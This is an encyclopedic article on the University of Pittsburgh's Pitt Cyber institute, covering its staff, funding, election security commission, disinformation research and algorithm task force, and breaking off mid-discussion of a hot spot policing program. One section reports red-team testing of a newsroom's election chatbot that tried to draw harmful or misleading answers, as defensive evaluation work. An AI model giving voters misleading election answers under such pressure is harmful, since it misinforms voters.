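# Pitt Cyber: the University of Pittsburgh's Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security

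## What Pitt Cyber is, who runs it and who pays for it

The University of Pittsburgh Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security, or Pitt Cyber, is a research and policy institute at a large public university in western Pennsylvania. It opened in 2017 under David Hickton, a former federal prosecutor, who was still its director in late 2026. Pitt Cyber says it studies "networks, data, and algorithms" and the changing gaps among law, policy and technology. In practice, it has worked on voting machines, online disinformation, the software local governments use to make decisions about residents, and computer security classes for teenagers. It is best known for two expert panels: a commission on Pennsylvania's election security, which published its recommendations in January 2019, and the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, which reported in March 2022.

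Pitt Cyber is small. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists six staff members, two of whom are professors in the university's schools. The courses and the graduate certificate in the field also belong to those schools. The institute does most of its work by bringing together people who work elsewhere to take up a problem.

### Algorithmic accountability and the outside panel

Algorithmic accountability means that those who use an algorithm to make decisions must disclose it, justify it and answer for its effects. If a city housing office ranked applicants for repair grants by a computed score, disclosure would require it to tell residents that the score exists, which records go into it and how much weight the staff give it. To justify the score, the office would need to show how often it is wrong, whether it errs more often for some neighborhoods or racial groups than for others, and whether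 it does better than the caseworkers did without it. To answer for the score's effects, the office would need to let applicants appeal wrong scores, and someone in government would need the authority to change the system or switch it off.

Publishing a scoring formula does little for an applicant if nobody may overrule the result, and an appeal process doesn't help people who never learn that a score was used. Scores can also repeat past bias. If inspectors spent years visiting poor neighborhoods more often than rich ones, the city's files will show more violations there, and a score based on those files will reflect that imbalance. Hickton raised this concern in Pitt Cyber's *2021 Year in Review* (2021), saying that governments turn to algorithms for efficiency and that oversight has to keep the systems from reinforcing historical discrimination.

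A university panel can be a good place for such questions because the agency that runs the system has a stake in the answer, its vendor may regard the inner workings as a trade secret, and a city council may have no statistician to call on. A university already employs people who know statistics, administrative law and social work, and it can invite advocates, former officials and scholars from elsewhere to join them. But such a panel cannot compel an agency to hand over documents or follow its advice, so it depends on cooperation while it works and on publicity and official goodwill afterward.

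Its independence is also a matter of degree. Members of both Pittsburgh panels served in a personal capacity, but Hickton co-chaired the commission, and two of the institute's staff, Beth Schwanke and Christopher Deluzio, sat on the task force. Pitt Cyber also has ties to the governments it studies. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services contributed expertise to a student competition described in Pitt Cyber's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), and by 2021 the department's director was on the government panel that advised the task force. Those ties may well have helped the task force get information from the county, and it is fair to ask whether they also softened its criticism.

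### Founding and leadership

Hickton was US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor, for western Pennsylvania from August 2010 to November 2016. His office indicted five members of China's military for stealing economic secrets from companies and organizations in Pittsburgh. Pitt Cyber's *David J. Hickton JD* describes that case as the first of its kind. His office also charged Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian creator of the GameOver Zeus malware.

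The university announced David Hickton's appointment as founding director early in 2017. In Pitt Chronicle's *Former U.S. Attorney David J. Hickton Appointed Founding Director*, the provost, Patricia Beeson, said that Pitt already had faculty working on cyber law, policy, security and technology, and that Hickton would bring them together. The chancellor, Patrick Gallagher, hoped for a contribution to the national discussion of security and privacy. The Pitt News, the student paper, reported that Hickton was auditing classes to get a better sense of what the institute should do and had not decided whether it would offer its own courses.

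Hickton did know that he wanted the institute to cover more than security. He told WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station, that "cyber security" in the narrow sense sounded almost like "a protection agency", and that the institute should also help people make good use of the internet, in medical research for example. WESA also reported that Bogachev remained free in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecution had its limits, and Hickton was by then talking about developing laws and norms for digital space. Elections and government algorithms, the two subjects the institute later became known for, do not come up in any of these early accounts and seem not to have been part of the original pitch. Looking back in 2019, Hickton called the launch "an experiment."

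Schwanke, a lawyer who had directed policy outreach at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, became executive director early in the institute's history. *Cyber Institute Continues Steady Growth*, on the university's news site Pittwire, announced her arrival and that of Michael Madison, a law professor and the first academic director. The academic director brings in the university's researchers and builds research programs that cross departments. Madison held the post until July 2019, when Michael Colaresi, a political scientist who works with machine learning, took over. Pitt Cyber (2023) named Yu-Ru Lin, who studies social and political networks computationally, as his successor on June 28, 2023. Colaresi had by then become the university's first vice provost for data science.

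The post of policy director did not last as long. Deluzio held it throughout the election commission, which he and Schwanke staffed, and for most of the task force's work. He then won the seat in Congress for Pennsylvania's 17th district, and was in his first term when Jessica Kuntz came from the State Department to replace him, according to *Pitt Cyber announced 2 new staff members* in the university's Pittwire. By the end of 2024 the staff list had no policy director, but it included a director of policy research, Elise Silva, who three years earlier had been a doctoral student and research associate in the institute's Disinformation Lab.

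Hickton was away from May 2020 to June 2021, serving as staff director and senior counsel of a US House of Representatives subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis. The task force hosted by the institute had started work in January 2020, so Hickton, the institute's founder, was absent for more than a year of that work.

He was back in the post long before October 2026, when he testified on AI to a committee of the Irish parliament. *David Hickton addresses Oireachtas AI Committee on cyber resilience*, published by ADAPT, a research center in Dublin that works with the institute, gives his title as founding director. In May 2026, Pitt Cyber's *People* page still listed an executive director, a research and academic director and a director of policy research, the posts that Schwanke, Lin and Silva held at the end of 2024. It also listed a director for the Civic Resilience Initiative, the institute's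 program on local news and information, but again no policy director.

### Borrowed faculty and small grants

An affiliate scholar is a Pitt faculty member who joins the institute's research community while keeping a job in another school or department. The institute listed 59 in 2019 and 98 in 2024, among them engineers, lawyers, psychiatrists, librarians and the chair of the English department. Affiliate practice scholars come from outside the university and bring working experience. The 2026 group included security executives from the bank PNC, the manufacturer 3M and the software company Oracle.

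Affiliates are only loosely tied to the institute, and they make it look larger than it is. The affiliates' publications that Pitt Cyber listed for 2021 included papers on screening adolescents for depression and on automation in China's job market, which would presumably have appeared without the institute. The staff's own output is easier to judge. Pitt Cyber listed ten items for 2024, half of them commentary for outlets such as The Hill and Tech Policy Press. The rest included a survey of where southwestern Pennsylvanians get their news and a study of how cities buy AI. Affiliates matter more when a project needs people. The Disinformation Lab opened in June 2021 with a team of twenty from across the university, only one of whom, Schwanke, held a full-time administrative post at Pitt Cyber.

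Pitt Cyber also draws faculty in with seed funding. The Pitt Cyber Accelerator Grants, which began in 2018, pay for the first stage of a project. When it announced the program, Pitt Cyber said it hoped the university, government, philanthropy or industry might fund the next stage. The first round funded six projects, including technical support for a course on legal data analytics and a study of how attackers could feed false data into an electricity grid. The lists for that round and for 2019, 2021 and 2024 include twenty projects in total, but there were other rounds, so the full number is higher. The announcements list the winners but not the amounts they received. The program was still running in 2026, when Pitt Cyber set October 9 as the opening date for fall applications.

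One seed grant went in 2020 to Lin and Sera Linardi, of Pitt's Graduate School of Public and International Affairs, for a project on openness between police and residents. Allegheny County has more than 100 police departments, so residents may not know how to find the rules that bind a local officer or where to complain. The project grew into the Allegheny County Policing Project, which had more than 180 volunteers and built a searchable library of nearly 100 police contracts, a map of the departments and a guide to filing a misconduct complaint. It is hard to tell how residents used this information, because Pitt Cyber gave no figures for complaints filed or contracts changed. It did quote the head of a community group who expected the data to help with organizing.

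A second case is suggestive at best. Daniel Cole, an engineer, shared a first-round grant in 2018 for a workshop on securing the industrial internet. By 2024 he was leading Pitt's new Cyber Energy Center, with support from the US Department of Energy, and had won another accelerator grant, with the political scientist Erica Owen, to study whether certified software could reduce cyber risk. The program hopes its seed grants will lead to federal money in this way. But Pitt Cyber has not credited the center to the 2018 workshop, and an engineer in that field might have found federal support anyway.

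The other five awards of 2024 covered a broad range of "cyber" topics. Ryan Shi and colleagues set out to detect paid promotion of medicines by social media influencers. Another team planned to have high school students design games about quantum computing. The remaining awards went to projects on privacy in shared health data and on how the shutdown of a wireless network affects people, and to a collaboration with archivists in Cape Town.

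Pitt Cyber also runs programs for high school and university students. From 2017 to 2024 it held CyberCamp every year, a free summer camp on cyber ethics and on protecting systems and networks. The camp drew 230 high school students in 2019, 100 when it was online in 2021, and nearly 150 in 2024. Hacking4Humanity is a competition for university students. In 2019 the entrants designed technology against human trafficking. By 2024 the subject was online hate, the competition accepted policy proposals as well as software, and the finalists presented their work to the Pennsylvania governor's office. Pitt Cyber also lists a Pitt Task Force on Broadband Access & Equity among its initiatives, but the program sections of the 2019, 2021 and 2024 annual reports don't include it.

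### Money

The university pays part of the institute's costs. In 2019 Pitt Cyber thanked the chancellor's and provost's offices, the law school and the university's IT department, which has also supported a technology post on the institute's staff. The annual reports contain no budget, so readers can't tell from them how much the university contributes or how its share of the institute's income compares with that of donors.

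Pitt Cyber's outside money comes project by project, mostly from foundations in and around Pittsburgh. Two sums are on record. In 2024 Pitt Cyber announced $100,000 from The Heinz Endowments for the Disinformation Lab to develop resources for local "stewards of information" and study residents' habits and trust. The Richard King Mellon Foundation awarded $308,000 over 18 months from April 2025 for a regional hub to train people for cybersecurity jobs (*Foundation Awards $2.6 Million in Grants to Help Train Workers*, 2025). The foundation hired a consulting firm, TEConomy Partners, to measure the economic effect of this grant and the others awarded with it.

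| Project | Outside funders | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|
| Election security commission | Heinz Endowments; Charles H. Spang Fund of the Pittsburgh Foundation | Not given |
| Task force on public algorithms | Heinz Endowments; Hillman Foundation | Not given |
| Disinformation Lab and Civic Resilience Initiative | Hillman Foundation; Heinz Endowments | $100,000 (Heinz, 2024) |
| Cyberbullying prevention research (2019) | AT&T | Not given |
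| CyberCamp (2024) | EQT Foundation; Grable Foundation | Not given |
| Cybersecurity workforce hub | Richard King Mellon Foundation; Grable Foundation (planning only) | $308,000 (Richard King Mellon, 2025) |

The Heinz Endowments helped fund both panels and the disinformation work, giving it the widest reach of any funder across the institute's policy projects. Its president at the time, Grant Oliphant, was one of the election commission's twenty members, so he helped write recommendations that his foundation had helped fund. Nothing on record suggests that the foundation steered the findings. Pitt Cyber disclosed his membership and the funding in the same annual report but did not comment on the overlap.

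## Election security and election disinformation

In the 2018 midterm elections, about 83 percent of Pennsylvania's registered voters lived in precincts that used direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machines that stored votes only in memory, with no paper record, according to StateScoop's *State's voting machines pose 'clear and present danger'*. Fifty of the state's 67 counties used these machines, and only thirteen used scanned paper ballots as their main polling place equipment.

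### Why a paperless result can't be checked

An audit compares a reported total with evidence that the counting software could not have altered. On a paperless machine, the only evidence is the memory that the software wrote. Suppose 300 people vote on one machine and a fault moves 20 votes from one candidate to another as it stores them. The machine will report the wrong total on election night and every time officials rerun it. With paper ballots, officials could count the 300 sheets by hand and find the error. Pennsylvania law already required counties to recount a random sample of 2 percent of their votes or 2,000 ballots, whichever was less, but counties with paperless machines could only rerun the machines' totals.

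Keeping the machines off the internet reduced the danger but did not remove it. Before each election someone has to load them with a file of races and candidates, which could carry malware. Deluzio (2019) told legislators in *Testimony Submitted to the Pennsylvania Senate State Government Committee* that about 40 percent of counties left this job to private vendors in late 2017. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the commission that an attacker could collect vendor employees' email addresses, trick an employee into opening an infected attachment, and alter the software that the vendor later installed on county machines.

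There was no public evidence that anyone had changed a recent election result this way, in Pennsylvania or elsewhere. But an adversary could have falsely claimed to have hacked the machines, and officials with no paper records to count would have struggled to prove otherwise.

### The commission

Hickton and Paul McNulty, the president of Grove City College, convened the Blue Ribbon Commission on Pennsylvania's Election Security in May 2018. McNulty had been deputy attorney general under George W. Bush, while Hickton had served under Barack Obama. The other eighteen members included a retired judge, a former state senator and the president of the state's League of Women Voters. The commission also had three senior advisers, including former governor Dick Thornburgh.

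Two commission members had an interest in the outcome. Douglas Hill ran the association of county commissioners, whose members would have to buy any new machines. Marian Schneider was president of Verified Voting, which campaigns for paper ballots and audits and was the commission's partner. With that partner, the commission was always likely to favor paper. Still, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reached the same conclusion in 2018, and the commission found little disagreement among computer scientists.

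The members heard from election officials and security experts, took public comments and watched a demonstration of new voting systems. In September 2018, they issued interim recommendations to replace the paperless machines and help counties pay for the replacements. The following month, *Written Testimony Submitted to the House State Government Committee* (Hickton and McNulty, 2018) addressed the security of the voter rolls. The members published their final report, with eleven recommendations, on January 29, 2019.

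### What the commission recommended

In *Study and Recommendations*, the Blue Ribbon Commission on Pennsylvania's Election Security made new voting machines its first priority. It asked counties to switch to ballots that voters mark by hand or with a ballot-marking device before 2020, and preferably by November 2019. It also asked the state to decertify direct-recording electronic (DRE) machines after December 31, 2019. This included models that print a paper trail, because voters rarely read the printout and the paper can be fragile and hard to audit.

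Ballot-marking devices let many people with disabilities vote privately. The commission also had reservations about them, because some could print on a ballot after the voter's last chance to check it and others did not let every disabled voter check and cast the ballot without help. Deluzio later told senators that the safest and cheapest option was to use hand-marked ballots and a scanner, with marking devices for voters who need them.

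The state estimated that replacing the machines would cost between $95 million and $153 million. The county commissioners' association put the figure at $125 million, or $9.76 per Pennsylvanian. Federal grants and the state's match came to only about $14 million. The commission asked the legislature and Congress for more funding and suggested that the state issue bonds. It also proposed a permanent fund, since counties could expect to replace their equipment every 10 to 15 years.

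Federal officials said Russian operatives had targeted Pennsylvania's voter registration system, the Statewide Uniform Registry of Electors (SURE), before the 2016 election, though no public evidence showed that they got in. Someone with stolen driver's license or Social Security numbers might use the online registration form to change other people's records. Harvard researchers estimated in 2017 that an attack costing $315 could affect 10 percent of the state's vote. Election officials disputed parts of that work, pointing to existing safeguards against bulk changes.

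The commission recommended a second identity check before any change to a voter's record, and letters to both the old and new address when a voter moved. It also said that when the state replaced SURE, it should own the new software's code and consider a vendor's security before signing a contract. More generally, the commission wanted better training and regular security assessments. Only eight of the 42 counties that answered an NBC News survey in 2017 said their election workers had received cybersecurity training.

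It recommended risk-limiting audits, in which officials check more ballots when the race is closer. They draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and compare them with the machine count. They stop once the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and may end up counting them all. The risk limit is the largest chance they will accept of letting a wrong result stand. With a limit of 5 percent, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome, provided the paper ballots are intact.

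The method can save a lot of work. The commission cited an estimate from *Politico* that a conventional audit of Colorado's 2016 presidential result would have required officials to count more than 32,000 ballots, compared with 142 using the new software. A closer race would need a larger sample.

The last four recommendations dealt with recovery after an attack or breakdown. State law had no explicit procedure for what to do if a flood or cyberattack interrupted an election. A state court had ruled in 1987 that judges had an implied power to suspend voting, and the commission wanted the legislature to put that power into law, with protections against partisan abuse. It also wanted every polling place with DRE machines to keep enough emergency paper ballots for two to three hours of peak voting.

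The commission could say little about how well officials would respond to a cyberattack, because state officials and several counties declined to show it their plans. They were reasonably concerned that the documents might help an attacker. The commission recommended improvements to these plans without having seen them.

### What it started and what it reinforced

Pennsylvania had begun to replace its machines before the commission existed. From February 2018, the state required any newly purchased system to have a paper record that officials could audit. On April 12, it told every county to select a system with a voter-verifiable paper record by the end of 2019. While the commission worked, the state also settled a lawsuit by Jill Stein, the Green Party's 2016 presidential candidate, by promising paper ballots for every voter by the 2020 primaries and stronger audits by the 2022 general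 election.

The other recommendations had different starting points:

| Recommendation | Position when the commission reported |
|---|---|
| 1. Replace DRE machines | State deadline of end of 2019 already in place |
| 2. Fund new machines | About $14 million available; officials exploring other financing |
| 3. Adopt security practices | Several already in state guidance |
| 4. Train election officials | Training for state staff; county training planned |
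| 5. Assess security | Federal assessments of state systems before the 2016 and 2018 elections |
| 6. Choose SURE's replacement carefully | Replacement planned; auditor general's review announced |
| 7. Require risk-limiting audits | Settlement required better audits but not this method |
| 8. Improve cyberattack response plans | Plans existed but were confidential |
| 9. Set rules for interrupted elections | No explicit procedure in state law |
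| 10. Prepare for voting machine failures | State advised emergency ballots for 20 percent of registered voters |
| 11. Prepare for failures of electronic voter lists | Paper backups in use; no set quantity of provisional ballots |

The commission therefore can't take credit for the decision to abandon paperless machines, but it did defend that decision. In March 2019, Deluzio testified against Senate Bill 48. The amended bill (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *Pennsylvania 2019 SB48 Amended*, 2019) would have barred the state from decertifying equipment in half or more of the counties until the state met new conditions. Deluzio warned that the bill would probably delay replacement of the machines and leave Pennsylvania as one of the few easy targets in the 2020 elections. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in July.

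The commission is more likely to have influenced the funding. In January it had urged the state to consider bonds. In March, Wolf was still requesting $75 million over five years through the budget. A funding bill then failed in a dispute between Wolf and the Republican-controlled legislature, and he ordered a bond issue of up to $90 million to repay counties 60 percent of their costs, NBC Philadelphia reported. The timing fits the commission's advice, but state officials were already looking for ways to finance the machines and may have chosen bonds on their own.

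Act 77, the election law that Governor Wolf signed on October 31, 2019, included the $90 million for election security. MeriTalk's *Pennsylvania Governor Signs Bill for $90M in Election Security Spending* linked the money to the state's April 2018 order. Schneider, speaking for Verified Voting, said the law removed all doubt about the state's authority to borrow.

A state financing agency approved the bonds in February 2020, according to WITF's *$90M bond issue for voting machines clears state financing agency* (2020). By then counties expected to claim about $136.5 million in costs, as WHYY's *$90M bond issue for voting machines clears Pa. financing agency* reported. The state would cover 60 percent of that, about $82 million, leaving counties with nearly $55 million.

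Every county had machines with a paper record by the June 2020 primary, but some did not buy the kind the commission preferred. ACLU-PA's *Outline of Election Reform Provisions* (2020) describes the bond money as paying for upgrades with "a verifiable paper trail", a looser standard than a ballot the voter marks. Allegheny County chose hand-marked ballots. The commission had made its case to the county's elections board in June and August 2019, according to Pitt Cyber's *Additional Commission Documents*. Philadelphia and Northampton County bought the ExpressVote XL, a touchscreen machine that prints the voter's choices on a card behind glass and then counts the card.

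In November 2019, Northampton's new voting machines credited a candidate for judge with almost no votes, and officials used the paper cards to establish the correct count. The old machines kept no paper record that officials could have recounted.

Risk-limiting audits took longer to arrive. After pilots, the state directed all counties to take part in them starting with the November 2022 general election. The commission had wanted a law instead of a directive, since a later administration could not withdraw a law on its own. The state was slower still to replace SURE, its voter registration system. In January 2019 the commission expected the replacement to begin within about three years, but counties were still using SURE in the 2024 election.

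The federal government also did not become the steady source of money that the commission had hoped for. Pennsylvania received $13.5 million in federal election security grants in 2018. Its 2024 grant was $1 million, and the state planned to pass half of that to the counties, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Help America Vote Act (HAVA) 2024 Election Security Grant Fund*. That would average less than $7,500 per county. The commission's report cited the department's rough estimate that a security assessment for a single county could cost $50,000 to $100,000 at the high end.

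### From machines to false claims

During the 2020 campaign, Pitt Cyber's election advice was mostly about the pandemic. In May it recommended expanding voting by mail, avoiding online voting and recruiting poll workers at lower risk from the virus, according to Pittwire's *Institute for Cyber Law, Policy, and Security*. After the election, Donald Trump and his allies spread false claims of fraud in Pennsylvania. The commission had pictured a foreign adversary lying about a count that nobody could check, but these claims came from inside the country, and many voters believed them even though officials could check the count against paper records.

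The Pitt Disinformation Lab opened in June 2021. Under Colaresi, it set out to build a local system for detecting, understanding and answering malicious influence online, according to Pittwire's *Pitt Disinformation Lab Launches* (2021). Erdley, in *New Pitt Lab to combat digital disinformation*, described the plan as a network of people in the community. The lab's staff noticed that the same false stories about election security came back in different years, places and online platforms, so a rebuttal prepared for one election might be useful in the next.

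Pitt Cyber no longer lists the lab among its initiatives. The Civic Resilience Initiative now covers this area and has a broader purpose. Pitt Cyber's *Civic Resilience Initiative* describes work with community organizations on how digital technology affects civic life and local information. Much of that work starts with the question of where people in the region get their news.

Pitt Cyber and the university's social research center surveyed residents of Allegheny County and the surrounding area between April 20 and May 19, 2023. They emailed people who had signed up for earlier community research, and offered increasingly large gift card payments to groups underrepresented among the respondents. *News Sources and Trust in Information in Southwest Pennsylvania* (Silva and Putnam, 2024) analyzed 1,385 completed surveys, weighting the answers by gender, age, race, education and party so that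 the sample more closely matched each county's population.

People who join a research registry and answer surveys by email may well be more trusting, or more comfortable online, than neighbors of the same age and party, and weighting cannot correct for every such difference. The percentages are better read as rough estimates for the region.

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that social media was most responsible for the influence of false information. When asked about their own community, 73 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans ranked it first. For the country as a whole, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans did, while 16 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans put television first. About a third of respondents in each party were extremely concerned about the effect of false information on people with different politics, but only 18 percent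 of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans were as concerned about its effect on their friends and family.

Facebook was important for local news. About half of the women and a third of the men who used it belonged to a locally run group for news and information. Silva and Putnam compared the size of these groups with newspaper circulation, but the comparison probably overstates Facebook's reach, since people can join a group and never look at it again. They also found that respondents who thought they encountered a lot of false information were less likely to trust other people, though they noted that the survey could not show why.

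As part of the initiative, Silva worked with Whitehall Public Library, south of Pittsburgh, to write a guide for librarians. It includes templates for talking with patrons one on one about their information habits. The survey found that people already worry about false information but tend to see it as someone else's weakness, so individual conversations suit its findings better than a general warning about fake news would.

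In October 2024, Pitt Cyber also published a free online timeline of social media companies' policies on US elections since 2016. Companies have changed these policies repeatedly, and the timeline lets reporters and researchers check what a platform allowed during a particular campaign. It came out only weeks before the presidential election, so it was probably more useful for reviewing platforms' past conduct than for influencing what they did that year.

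### Testing an election chatbot

Pitt Cyber's election work overlapped with its work on AI in 2024, when Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, built a chatbot for voters. The Election Assistant used ChatGPT, but its developers restricted it largely to the newsroom's own reporting, according to RJI's *Your 2024 Election Assistant* (2024). The team had to update the tool when President Joe Biden left the race as they were finishing it, and again because of court challenges to mail voting.

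Spotlight PA asked Pitt Cyber to red-team the assistant by deliberately trying to make it give harmful or misleading answers. The researchers tested it before launch and analyzed more than 3,000 questions and answers before the election. *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming a Newsbot* (Silva, Franz and Kroehler, 2025) describes it as relatively safe, largely because its developers had built it around prepared questions and answers. The researchers did not publish an error rate, so readers can't compare the assistant's accuracy with that of other chatbots.

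The prepared answers kept the assistant from inventing facts, but they also left it unable to help with many reasonable questions. Silva and colleagues found that a voter might take a vague refusal for evasion or political bias, so they advised developers to explain what the tool covers and why it can't answer a particular question. Their testers also learned to look for replies that were accurate but might still make a skeptical reader suspicious. People had to check the translations extensively, since one mistake could mislead everyone who relied on that language.

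In the next version, for the 2025 election, the software drafted questions and answers from Spotlight PA's reporting and state election material, and journalists edited and fact-checked them. Staff reviewed conversations daily and published a list of corrected errors (Spotlight PA, *Your 2025 Election Assistant*, 2025).

Later tests of general chatbots have weakened the case for such tight limits. Silva and colleagues had doubted that generative AI could yet be both flexible and precise enough for election questions. In States United's *AI and Elections*, testers found errors in 6.9 percent of answers from Google's AI and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in the first of two rounds, run in late 2025 and early 2026, and no verifiable factual errors from either in the second. The chatbots still did not reliably send voters to official state sources, but a newsroom or election office can build its own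 tool to do so.

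## The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms

Pitt Cyber announced its second expert panel, the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, in January 2020, a year after the election commission, which had studied voting machines, published its final report. The task force studied software that many residents did not know their governments were using.

### Members and public meetings

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2020) reported that the organizers planned public meetings for March 2020 and a final report by summer 2021. The report came out in March 2022. It lists 21 members of the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, including a pediatrician who studies child abuse, a statistician, several law professors and a lawyer from the ACLU of Pennsylvania. Nine held posts at the University of Pittsburgh. Hickton initially chaired the task force, according to New Pittsburgh Courier's *Pitt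 creates task force to eliminate bias in municipal algorithms* (2020).

Seven city and county officials advised the task force but did not sign its report. Two worked for the county's Department of Human Services and one managed crime analysis for the Pittsburgh police, so they knew some of the systems through their jobs. The members could draw on that knowledge, but the agencies had no formal say in the conclusions.

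The task force initially planned four public meetings and held two before Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order. Both were in the Homewood neighborhood, and 47 people came in total. Outreach then moved online. A workshop at a university diversity forum drew just over 100 people, and ten attended a virtual meeting of a neighborhood group in Lawrenceville. An appearance on a Facebook program about COVID-19 for Black residents got more than 18,000 views, but few of those viewers could have joined the discussion. The public comments are therefore more useful as a list of concerns than as a measure of local opinion.

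At the meetings, most people first associated the word "algorithm" with advanced math. Even community leaders were surprised to learn how many algorithms local agencies used. Participants often complained that governments used data to decide whom to police or investigate rather than where to send help. They credited the county courts' pretrial risk assessment with limiting the influence of police and prosecutors over bail, but objected that it counted a person's age, address and employment and ignored the reasons someone might have missed a court date.

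Some participants wanted an independent board of experts to review algorithms, and monthly reports on failures and corrections. The task force's recommendations include neither.

### A broad definition and a narrow inquiry

The task force defined a public algorithmic system as any system, software or process that uses computation to aid or replace government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. It adapted the wording from Rashida Richardson, a law professor at Northeastern University. The definition covers a simple points formula as well as machine learning, and it applies even when an official makes the final decision. It excludes systems used by private employers and insurers, but includes a private company's system if a government relies on it.

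A narrower definition would have let an agency avoid scrutiny by saying that its software was not AI or only gave advice. But the broad definition also covers a lot of harmless software, so the task force matched the amount of scrutiny to the risk.

The task force found that governments in the region used many algorithmic systems, including software that times traffic lights, detects gunshots and predicts fires in commercial buildings. It studied how governments had chosen and introduced these systems. It did not audit any of them, and relied on others' evaluations for evidence of how well they worked. It examined two cases in detail.

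### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when someone reports physical or sexual abuse of a child. Counties may dismiss less severe reports, such as those about neglect or truancy, without investigating. Since August 2016, Allegheny County's call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help them decide which of these less severe reports to investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool's score as an estimate of the chance that a child will face safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years.

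The software searches child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records and produces a score from 1 to 20. Only the call screener and a supervisor see the score, not investigators or judges.

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes the rules in effect in 2023. If anyone in the household scored 18 or more and a child under 16 was involved, staff had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the rule. If every score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven, the tool recommended dismissal. Staff decided the remaining cases themselves.

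The county built the tool to make these decisions more consistent. The county's analysis found that staff had previously dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The county probably used the model to rate those old cases. If so, the figures measure how often staff disagreed with the model, which may differ from how often staff were wrong.

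The county commissioned several outside reviews and published them. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, two ethicists judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. One of them worked at the University of Auckland, as did a member of the team that built the tool. A Stanford evaluation found that the tool helped staff identify more children who needed further help and narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case. The evaluation also found no decrease in repeat reports about children whose cases staff had dismissed.

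The task force praised the county for these reviews and for holding six meetings on the project with community groups, funders and others. It also disclosed that one of its members, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, had studied the tool with its developers. The report quotes an unnamed member who had served on the committee that chose the vendor. Such ties could soften criticism, although Chouldechova's 2018 paper with colleagues described the choice of a 20-point scale as "not a principled decision" and found that fewer than half of the people with the highest score were later removed from home.

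### What critics found in the tool

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, published a more critical analysis in 2023. They used records and model weights that the county gave them, mostly for the version in use in 2021.

One of their objections was to how the tool combines scores. It estimates the risk for each child but shows the call screener only the highest score in the household, or a single label. The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report of neglect concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, yet the tool labels the whole family high-risk because of the teenager's score. Under this method, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households received the high-risk label.

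The critics also objected to the use of jail and behavioral health records, which families can't change and which reflect past disparities in policing and treatment. The data analysis group HRDAG (2023) said such factors could cast "permanent suspicion" on parents with disabilities.

The county's web page now says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm", but the developers trained the tool to predict removal from home, which is an official response to suspected harm. The ACLU argued that the tool influences the outcome used to judge its accuracy. The county responds that judges order removals without seeing the score, and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers. This answers only part of the objection, because a family is much less likely to end up before a judge if the county never investigates it.

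The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by publication. That September, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarized a second Stanford evaluation in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The summary does not mention the ACLU's analysis. It reports that after the county introduced the tool and related policy changes, the gap between Black and white children shrank by 32 percent for investigations and 92 percent for case openings, and disappeared for removals within six months. The county marked only the case-opening result as statistically significant. A separate study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, using the county's data and a different method, found significant reductions in all three gaps.

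These results don't contradict the ACLU's. The ACLU measured how the tool labels households, while the Stanford team measured how the county treated otherwise similar children before and after it began using the tool. But the Stanford team judged similarity partly by AFST scores. If the score overstates the risk for Black families, that comparison wouldn't detect this. Most of the later period, October 2019 to March 2021, also fell during the pandemic.

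Staff may be partly responsible for the smaller gaps. Cheng and colleagues, whose work the ACLU cites, found that call screeners' decisions produced smaller racial disparities than strict adherence to the tool would have. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also reports that workers reduced the tool's bias by overriding it. More recent research on child welfare scores in general suggests that staff often don't follow them. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score.

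The task force's praise for the county's openness is fairly well supported, since the ACLU needed the county's data for its analysis. But the task force had ruled out an audit, so it was unlikely to find a problem like the household scoring on its own.

### The crime hot spot program

The second case was a predictive policing program that the Pittsburgh police began in 2017 with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers used five years of crime reports and about a million 911 calls to predict where serious violence was likely. Some of these places were "chronic" hot spots, with persistently high crime, and others were "temporary" ones, where a neural network predicted a flare-up in the following week. Each police zone received three of each kind to patrol.

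The researchers reported that serious violent crime was 25.3 percent lower in the hot spots with extra patrols than in the control hot spots. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* reports drops of 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The researchers found significant reductions from foot patrols but not from car patrols, and no sign that crime had moved elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence for sending officers on foot to likely trouble spots. It is weaker evidence on whether the software chose those spots better than police commanders would have, because it compared hot spots with and without the extra patrols.

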